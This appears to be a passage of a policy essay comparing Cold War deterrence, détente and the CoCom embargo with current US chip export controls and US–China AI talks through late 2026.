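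The first big clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but had no right to inspect the site. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet account plausible. He and his colleagues could study the outbreak on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994, they showed in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

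Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed Gorbachev in private, and American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

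Détente made this deception easier because the Convention let Moscow pose as having given up germ weapons. But it did not disarm the West. Nixon had already decided that the United States did not need germ weapons, and his speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. NATO's strength therefore limited what Moscow could gain by cheating. This is the clearest case of one track making up for a failure of the other. Nuclear deterrence could not have stopped an accidental outbreak from spreading across borders, however, and the people of Sverdlovsk had no protection.

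The programme continued under Gorbachev while he agreed to destroy the SS-20s with American inspectors watching. The same government kept one promise and broke another. An obvious difference is that inspectors could check only the first, which matters for any agreement on AI.

Even so, the cheating does not prove that the Soviet Union was an expansionist rival. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found no sign of one. If many of his colleagues believed the same thing, fear helped sustain the worst known violation of an arms agreement in the Cold War. Mutual inspections in the 1970s might have exposed the cheating or removed one excuse for it.

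### The war scare of 1983

In a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations were already terrible. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that officials at KGB headquarters had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

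American intelligence at first dismissed the danger, concluding in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine risk of imminent conflict. In 1990 the question was reviewed by the advisory board that had proposed Team B, which had complained in 1976 that American analysts took Soviet ambition too lightly. After more than 75 interviews and a review of hundreds of documents, the board criticized analysts for taking Soviet fear too lightly and wrote that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." Its findings stayed secret until 2015.

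*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) sets out the board's evidence and agrees with it. The Warsaw Pact flew more than 36 intelligence missions against the exercise and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. NATO had also added some alarming features. In the manoeuvres leading up to Able Archer, 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During the exercise, some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

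The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), thinks later accounts exaggerate the danger of war in 1983. He argues that most accounts of a near-war originate with Gordievsky, whose key evidence was a telegram that nobody has found in the archives. Gordievsky connected it to Project RYaN, a Soviet-bloc effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. But Miles uses East German and Czechoslovak files to show that RYaN was still a fledgling research project in 1983. Gordievsky acknowledged that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it.

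Warsaw Pact intelligence also knew a great deal about Able Archer in advance. An East German report described its scenario and explained that the nuclear part served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. The Soviet Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and discussed mainly domestic matters. According to Miles, the Warsaw Pact lifted its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise turned nuclear. This timing suggests that it did not expect a real attack.

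The Soviet witnesses disagree with one another, but less than it first appears, because a general staff can be very anxious without believing that a missile attack is imminent. Akhromeev called Gordievsky's story a self-serving falsification and said that the General Staff would not have shared such secrets with a KGB officer bound for a Western embassy. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but "never a 'war scare'". Batenin could not recall a more tense period since the Cuban missile crisis.

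Miles is more convincing than the board on whether Moscow nearly launched a pre-emptive strike. But the KGB's archives are still closed, and East European files are an imperfect guide to what Soviet commanders thought. The military measures that worried the board also happened, even if they were partly a show of readiness. Most likely, Soviet leaders seriously overestimated long-term American hostility but did not expect an attack that November. In July 1981, Yuri Andropov had told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war "but it is not willing to start a war".

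NATO's strength contributed to the tension, since the Pershing II could reach Soviet command centres with very little warning. The détente track did little to reduce it. The Helsinki Final Act required governments to announce manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but this rule was aimed at large troop movements and was ill-suited to a rehearsal by headquarters staff. The arms talks in Geneva were about to collapse.

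The most useful reassurance probably came from espionage. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Batenin said Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. Restraint by Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, may also have helped. He saw signs of a Soviet alert and did not recommend raising the American one. The governments' two-track policy of deterrence and détente had given him no guidance, and the board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" because nobody had told him what the Soviet measures might mean.

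Détente had more influence after the exercise. A week later, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. In 1986 the states that had signed at Helsinki agreed in Stockholm to give notice of much smaller manoeuvres and to accept inspections on their territory. These measures would have made it easier to tell an innocent exercise from preparations for a surprise attack.

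### The limits of a single case

Nobody can rerun the Cold War with strength alone or détente alone, but comparing different years within it helps a little. Moscow built up its biological programme when détente was at its height, and the war scare came when détente was at its weakest, which is roughly the pattern one would expect from Jervis's two errors. But Soviet leaders, weapons and the economy also changed between 1972 and 1983, so the pattern could have other causes.

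Much of the evidence about Soviet intentions comes from people explaining themselves after they had lost. Hines tried to correct for this by asking different people the same questions, separately where possible, and by interviewing the best-informed ones repeatedly over several years. He could not check their answers against the most important documents, because the Soviet military and party archives after 1963 were almost completely closed to him. Retired generals had an obvious reason to say they had only ever planned to defend themselves. Their accounts are most believable where they are embarrassing, as with Brezhnev's trembling or Surikov's doubts about Soviet missiles. Defectors had the opposite incentive, since a more frightening story made them more valuable to their new hosts.

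The absence of war is weaker evidence for NATO's policy than it seems, because a much more dangerous policy could well have had the same result. Suppose one policy carried a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year and a safer one carried a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of twenty years of peace would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, under the first policy and 0.999²⁰, or about 98 per cent, under the second. Someone who initially thought NATO was equally likely to have followed either kind of policy should, after twenty years of peace, raise the probability of the safer one only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82), or about 55 per cent.

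All histories of the Cold War were also written by people who survived it. If Able Archer had ended in war, the same arms, talks and alerts would look like a series of obvious mistakes. Small facts about how close a crisis came to war, such as the day the Warsaw Pact lifted its alert, are therefore better evidence of how safe the policy was than the long peace is.

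## Do chip export controls do what NATO's military strength did?

NATO kept forces to use if the Soviet Union attacked, but the United States applies chip export controls whether or not China attacks anyone. The controls are meant to slow China's progress in AI and protect an American lead. Their closest Cold War counterpart is the technology embargo that Western governments kept up against the Soviet bloc for about forty years, alongside NATO's armies.

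### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. In October 2022 it added advanced AI chips bound for China. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens.

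The bureau decides which chips to cover mainly by their performance. Its usual measure, total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's powerful H200 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,840 (990 × 16).

A company that wants to sell China a chip above the threshold has to apply for a licence. In 2022 the bureau said it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice comes close to a ban. It has since moved some chips to case-by-case review, which gives the exporter a real chance of approval.

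The bureau also restricts the machines that make advanced chips, because China would not need to import the chips if it could make them. Americans need a licence to help a Chinese factory produce the most advanced chips. They need one even if they do not know what the chips will be used for, because the bureau thinks China has deliberately blurred the line between civilian and military industry.

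Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply. The bureau reaches them through "foreign direct product" rules, which require a US licence for foreign-made goods if the makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American equipment, so the rules cover nearly all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the bureau used the rules against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, extended them to advanced computing in 2022, and extended them to more chips and chip-making machines in 2024.

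### From October 2022 to November 2026

Nvidia adapted quickly to the first rule, which covered its A100 and H100 chips. One criterion was how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap by judging chips on their total processing performance and their performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

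In December 2024 the Biden administration announced export controls to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The controls restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data, and blacklisted 140 more companies and organisations. The following month, just before leaving office, the administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close partners could have bought chips freely, most other countries would have faced limits, and China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial.

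The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025 without having enforced it. It imposed other controls that year and then relaxed them. In April it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in August it approved the sales on condition that the US government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. It also imposed licence requirements on chip-design software, then lifted them in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnet exports to American firms.

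In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip. The resulting rule, published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips.

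The government took 25 per cent through a tariff, which it charged when the Taiwanese-made chips entered the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) questions whether this was clearly legal, because Congress has banned fees connected with export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Either way, the government was licensing a rival to buy the chips and taking a share of the price, which is not how NATO treated its missiles.

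The latest change closed a large gap. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent time on them legally in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the exemption to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau decided that providing computing power remotely was not an export. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014, long before companies rented out AI chips by the thousand.

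On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Each H200 counts for 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, which is few by the standards of companies that train frontier models. The bureau also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American, and made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. It exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

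This rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. Only data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". News reports disagreed about the timing. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reported on 18 November that the rule was already in effect, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to obtain licences.

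The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted. The Treasury Secretary had also proposed the AI alert system, so the American pairing of the rule with that system looks a little more deliberate than the usual division of labour would suggest, although nobody seems to have published a strategy that joins the two.

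### Slowing a rival and deterring one

For deterrence to work, a rival has to believe that it can avoid harm by holding back. The Soviet Union could avoid a war with NATO by not invading West Germany. Leaving Taiwan alone would not spare China the chip controls, because the United States already applies them and has never said what China would have to do to end them.

The controls might even weaken deterrence. A war over Taiwan could destroy the island's chip factories, and China has less to lose from that if it cannot buy their best chips. The effect is probably small, since China would be risking so much else.

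Washington could use chips to deter China if it kept supplying them and threatened to stop if China took a specific action. The licensed H200 sales gave Washington something to withdraw, in principle. But the threat is only as strong as China's need for the chips, and Beijing has been limiting H200 imports.

The controls can support deterrence indirectly. If Chinese weapons designers have less computing power, Chinese weapons may improve more slowly, and the armed forces of the United States and its allies will remain stronger by comparison. Like NATO's armies, those forces deter an attack directly, and they would still deter China if the Commerce Department repealed every chip rule.

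Countries may also need a specific defence against AI, for example against a model that can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. A programme to repair those flaws before an attacker can use them would be the equivalent of an army able to halt an invasion. Chip controls may allow more time for these repairs, but they cannot replace them.

### A balance or a lead?

American officials want more in AI than the Harmel Report's "balance of forces". In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 opens with the president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

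Even the January 2026 rule, which loosened the controls, was designed to preserve a lead. The bureau cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and capped shipments of each chip to China at half the number American customers had received. The United States would therefore have at least twice as many of every chip sold under the rule, plus all the better chips it did not sell to China. Under the same principle, NATO would have demanded a permanent two-to-one advantage in tanks.

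In 1967, NATO faced many more Soviet divisions than it had, and it relied partly on better technology to make up the difference. An American planner could similarly argue that the United States needs better AI to offset the ships and missiles that China can concentrate near Taiwan. That is a reasonable argument for a lead in particular military uses. But it does not justify the whole policy, because the export controls restrict the chips behind all frontier models, including those that companies use to write software or design drugs.

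Defenders of the controls reply more broadly that a lead makes everyone safer. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire called controls on chips and chip-making tools critical to keeping American leadership in AI. One argument for that leadership is that a company well ahead of its competitors can delay a dangerous model while it runs more tests, whereas a company level with them may feel it has to release the model at once.

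The argument depends on the leader doing this. A government that wants as large a lead as possible will be reluctant to let its companies give any of it up. A company may also care mainly about its lead over another American company, which chip controls on China do not increase. Still, the argument has some force, because a government considering a slowdown would find it much harder to order one if a Chinese laboratory were a week behind.

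The other argument is that a lead gives the United States something to bargain with. NATO's missiles of 1979 eventually worked this way, since Reagan could trade them for the SS-20s. Chip controls could be traded for Chinese commitments on AI safety, or for inspections of data centres. But American negotiators kept the controls out of the September talks on the alert system. The Trump administration has been more willing to use them in trade negotiations, as it did with design software and magnets. The Congressional Research Service reports that it also held back new controls during tariff talks. Some former officials object that this invites China to bargain over American security measures. The objection seems right about magnets, but it would apply less to trading chips for verified limits on dangerous AI, because both sides of that bargain would concern security.

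Jervis also warned that a state which becomes much stronger than its neighbours gives them a new reason to arm. The weaker side could accept a balance, but no Chinese government is likely to accept a policy that keeps China permanently behind.

### CoCom, the closer precedent

The United States and its main European allies began jointly restricting exports to Communist countries in 1949. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in Paris in January 1950. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. No treaty bound the members. They made decisions unanimously, and each government enforced the lists on its own companies.

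Most of the governments that approved the Harmel Report also took part in the CoCom embargo, but they did not mention it in the report. The embargo supported NATO's military strength by making it harder for Soviet factories to match Western weapons, and it stayed in place while diplomats negotiated. It was not itself part of the strength that deterred the Soviet Union, or part of détente. Chip controls play much the same role today.

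China was under this embargo too. During the Korean War, CoCom's members applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union, and they kept this "China differential" until Britain abandoned it in 1957. In the 1980s they reversed the differential and let China buy technology they still denied to Moscow, because they now saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

The embargo loosened as détente advanced. In 1969 Congress replaced a 1949 law that had let the government refuse an export licence because a good would help the Soviet economy. The new law encouraged trade and focused controls on military uses. Members of CoCom could also ask the committee for exceptions to its lists. By the late 1970s they were asking for hundreds a year, and the committee granted most of them. The United States was among the most frequent applicants.

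Some of the sales caused lasting arguments. In 1972 the Nixon administration let a Vermont company sell the Soviet Union 164 precision machines for grinding tiny ball bearings, a sale that Washington had blocked in the early 1960s. Critics later blamed the machines for making Soviet missiles more accurate, since guidance systems use such bearings. Others replied that Moscow could have bought similar machines elsewhere or made the bearings with older ones. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States stopped agreeing to exceptions for the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration pushed the allies to tighten the lists.

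The best-known violation of CoCom's rules became public in 1987. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard four huge computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers. The sellers told their governments that the machines were simpler models that needed no special approval. CoCom learned about the sale from a man who had worked for the Japanese trading company involved.

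Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress imposed sanctions on the companies. The military damage is harder to judge. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, had shown Moscow how easily the US Navy could track them. Norwegian police also found that firms in other allied countries had sold the Soviet Union similar machines for years. So the case is better evidence that companies were evading the embargo than that this one sale changed the naval balance.

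Chip controls leak in similar ways. The Congressional Research Service describes how Huawei used other design firms to get its AI chips made in Taiwan despite the foreign direct product rules. In July 2025, the American software company Cadence pleaded guilty to charges over selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. In both the Soviet and Chinese cases, governments relied on companies to identify their real customers, and the companies had a financial reason not to look very hard.

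The Soviet Union lagged in computing partly for reasons other than CoCom's embargo. Soviet planners chose in the 1960s to copy IBM's machines, and their factories produced unreliable components. The KGB also got around the embargo by stealing much of what the West would not sell. But the gap in computing became large, and Soviet officers noticed. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that would require a political one. If the embargo added even a few years to that gap, it added to the pressure for reform that Gorbachev later acted on.

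CoCom's task was easier for two reasons. The Soviet Union bought and sold little high technology on world markets, so Western companies lost less by not selling to it. The allies had also agreed on the lists of restricted goods, even if they quarrelled over them. The United States has negotiated similar controls on chip-making machines with Japan and the Netherlands, but it applies many of its other rules to foreign companies without their governments' consent.

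### What the controls have achieved so far

The United States has far more computing power than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers and classified them by location, so any that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese. Even so, these problems alone cannot explain a five-to-one ratio.

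The gap between the models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American ones. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that openly downloadable models were six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity, which matters more for military purposes. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably wider than either figure.

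A country can be far behind in chips and only a little behind in models because models depend on more than chips. Researchers publish many of their methods, and a follower can skip the experiments that failed. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chip controls do not directly prevent distillation. If the American official is right, improvements in American models also help Chinese companies improve their own.

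The chip shortage probably hurts China less in the quality of its best models than in serving customers and running many experiments at once, which also take computing power. A comparison of the best models does not measure those effects, so a three-month gap does not prove that the controls have failed. Chinese companies might be level or ahead without the controls, though nobody can observe that alternative.

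Chip smuggling and the renting of computing power have reduced the controls' effect by an unknown amount. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. This was legal, and the November rule is meant to stop it. Johnson adds that, according to some reports, part of the hardware may have gone to China itself, which would have been illegal.

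The H200 sales are a strange test of the policy, because the American government allowed them and the Chinese government mostly did not. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in August. Nvidia beat its forecast, with $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

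Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips. About 600,000 more were reportedly held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. These chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so most of that stock cannot be part of the $2.4 billion.

AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies' demand for computing power was growing while Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, so the small number of deliveries does not mean that the companies had enough chips. In November 2026, China's own restrictions limited its imports of H200-class chips more than American controls did. American controls still matter for better chips and for the machines that make them.

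China's domestic chip industry is growing under both sets of restrictions. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers would take half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Critics see this growth as proof that the controls backfired. The controls probably did speed it up, since they guaranteed Chinese chip-makers customers who could not buy better products abroad. But Beijing set the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule, and would have pursued it anyway.

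A share of the Chinese market is also a poor measure of quality or quantity. Chinese manufacturers still struggle to obtain high-bandwidth memory, and they cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. The controls on other tools have been looser. American exports of chip-making equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, but that was still three times the 2014 figure. The chairmen of two House committees have since asked for tighter limits, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026), as China appears to be making breakthroughs that Washington had hoped to prevent.

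The claim that a lead improves safety depends on how long the lead is. If the best Chinese model is three months behind, an American company that held back its next model for three months of testing could lose its whole advantage among publicly available models, though its unreleased models would give it some extra margin. Controls on chip-making tools might widen the gap, but they take years to have their full effect, and a decision whether to delay a dangerous model may come sooner.

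## What have US–China talks on AI produced?

The American and Chinese governments have published only a few sentences of agreed results in three years of talks on AI. In 2024 they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel. Neither government has had to give up anything it wanted to keep. This is still an improvement on early 2023, when their armed forces were barely speaking.

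### From California to Geneva

In August 2022 China cancelled several kinds of military contact with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 to repair some of the damage. They restored the military contacts and agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. They did not pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, although press reports had predicted that they would.

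American and Chinese officials held the promised talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments later spoke of a second round, but none took place before Biden left office. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, calls the results of these discussions "modest".

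The two countries cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military uses.

### The promise about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024. They signed nothing, but the two governments separately reported that the leaders had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not say what that would involve.

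The United States had already made a broader promise in 2022, when it joined Britain and France in committing to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. That September about 60 governments, including that of the United States, endorsed nearly the same wording at a summit on military AI in Seoul. China refused, though it may have objected to other parts of the document, which covered many military uses of AI. Two months later Xi accepted a version that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

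Unofficial meetings, known as "Track 2" dialogues, had prepared the way for official diplomacy. In these meetings, academics, retired officers and former officials discuss subjects that their governments will not yet touch, and then report back. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in both capitals were almost convinced that the other country was putting AI on or very near the nuclear button, even though the AI of the time was often brittle and nobody could explain its behaviour. Edelman credits non-governmental groups with keeping the discussion alive under presidents of both parties until quiet official diplomacy completed the work. Brookings has some interest in this account, since it has run one of these dialogues with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019, but the account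 is plausible because the two governments had few other places to discuss the subject.

The Lima wording covers one step in a long process. Radars and satellites scan for missiles, software and officers assess whether a signal is real, and staff prepare options before a leader chooses one. People and machines then transmit and carry out the order. An AI could classify the signals, estimate the number of incoming missiles and rank the possible responses. Both governments would still be keeping their promise if a person made the final choice, even if that person had only five minutes to decide and no information besides the AI's.

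A false alarm shows why the earlier stages matter. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported missiles flying from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and told his superiors. He had no authority to launch anything, so a government could replace him with an AI model without contradicting the Lima statement.

The two leaders also didn't define "human control." In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders to its missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership. In most accounts, Soviet leaders had to activate it and a few officers in a bunker had to make the final decision. The Lima statement doesn't rule out the argument that a government could automate the officers' decision and still have human control, because a human had decided in advance by activating the system.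 The statement doesn't cover AI-directed conventional attacks or cyberattacks on the other side's radars, which might frighten a government into using nuclear weapons, and it provides no way to check compliance.

This is why some people think the promise was worth very little. Patricia Kim, in the same Brookings collection, writes that implementation and verification "will, of course, matter far more than rhetoric". A sceptic could go further and argue that no president wants to let a machine start a nuclear war, and that a Communist Party that guards its control over the army has even less reason to. If neither government meant to do it, they gave up nothing by promising not to, and a rival of either type would have made the same promise.

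Edelman thinks the statement may have opened the way to discussing China's nuclear forces. Beijing has long avoided serious discussion of them, usually arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700 in its stockpile. In July 2024 Beijing suspended a round of arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi's agreement to any sentence about nuclear weapons four months later was a real change, although Edelman adds that it was one "in a small way".

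The sceptics are right that the promise is weak evidence of Chinese or American intentions. Its value lies in easing the suspicion that Edelman describes, because a military that believes its rival is automating nuclear decisions may feel that it has to do the same to keep up. In Trager's model, even statements that require no sacrifice can change what an adversary believes, which suggests that a denial from both leaders could ease that pressure a little. The denial would help more if officers from both sides then explained which parts of their systems used AI, but no such talks seem to have followed.

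Later votes at the United Nations don't suggest much appetite for going further. In late 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control systems, but the United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. The American vote did not break the Lima promise, since the resolution covered whole command systems, not only the decision to fire. But in 2022 Washington had volunteered a promise about those wider systems. In December 2024 Congress declared in the annual defence act that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action, so the American side of the Lima promise has some support in domestic law. Nothing comparable is publicly known on the Chinese side.

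### A year without talks

Three months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Camp and Bachman wrote that his administration had not indicated whether it would continue the AI dialogue. They proposed a leaders' summit with AI at the top of the agenda, more technical experts in unofficial meetings, and official talks on military AI that would build on the Lima statement.

The two governments held no official AI dialogue in 2025. They spent most of the year fighting over tariffs, chips and rare-earth minerals, and when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, their main achievement was a trade truce. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and offered to host it in Shanghai.

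The 2023 agreement did not specify how often officials should meet or who should arrange the meetings, so a new president could end the talks without breaking any promise. NATO's détente policy was harder to abandon, because the governments that later took office in Washington, Bonn and London inherited the published Harmel Report and allies who expected them to follow it.

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 restarted the process. The two leaders agreed to build what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and their governments agreed to open new talks on AI safety. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington promote deals while Beijing promoted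 a doctrine. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai were more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic.

Some in China doubted that the United States wanted talks for the sake of safety. When news of the planned dialogue emerged in July, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI despite the talks, which it did in November.

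### The September agreement

The first AI dialogue of Trump's second term was part of a trade negotiation. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that officials had held it during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent handled AI in September alongside tariff cuts and investment, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks two years earlier.

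A large advantage of this arrangement is that trade officials on both sides meet often and have political backing. There have been eight rounds of trade consultations and only one meeting in Geneva. But trade officials know little about nuclear command or testing AI models, and a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks as well.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly and colleagues wrote on the last day that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but a few hours later the White House announced the outline of one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two texts, set out in ChinaTechNews'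 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next one due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

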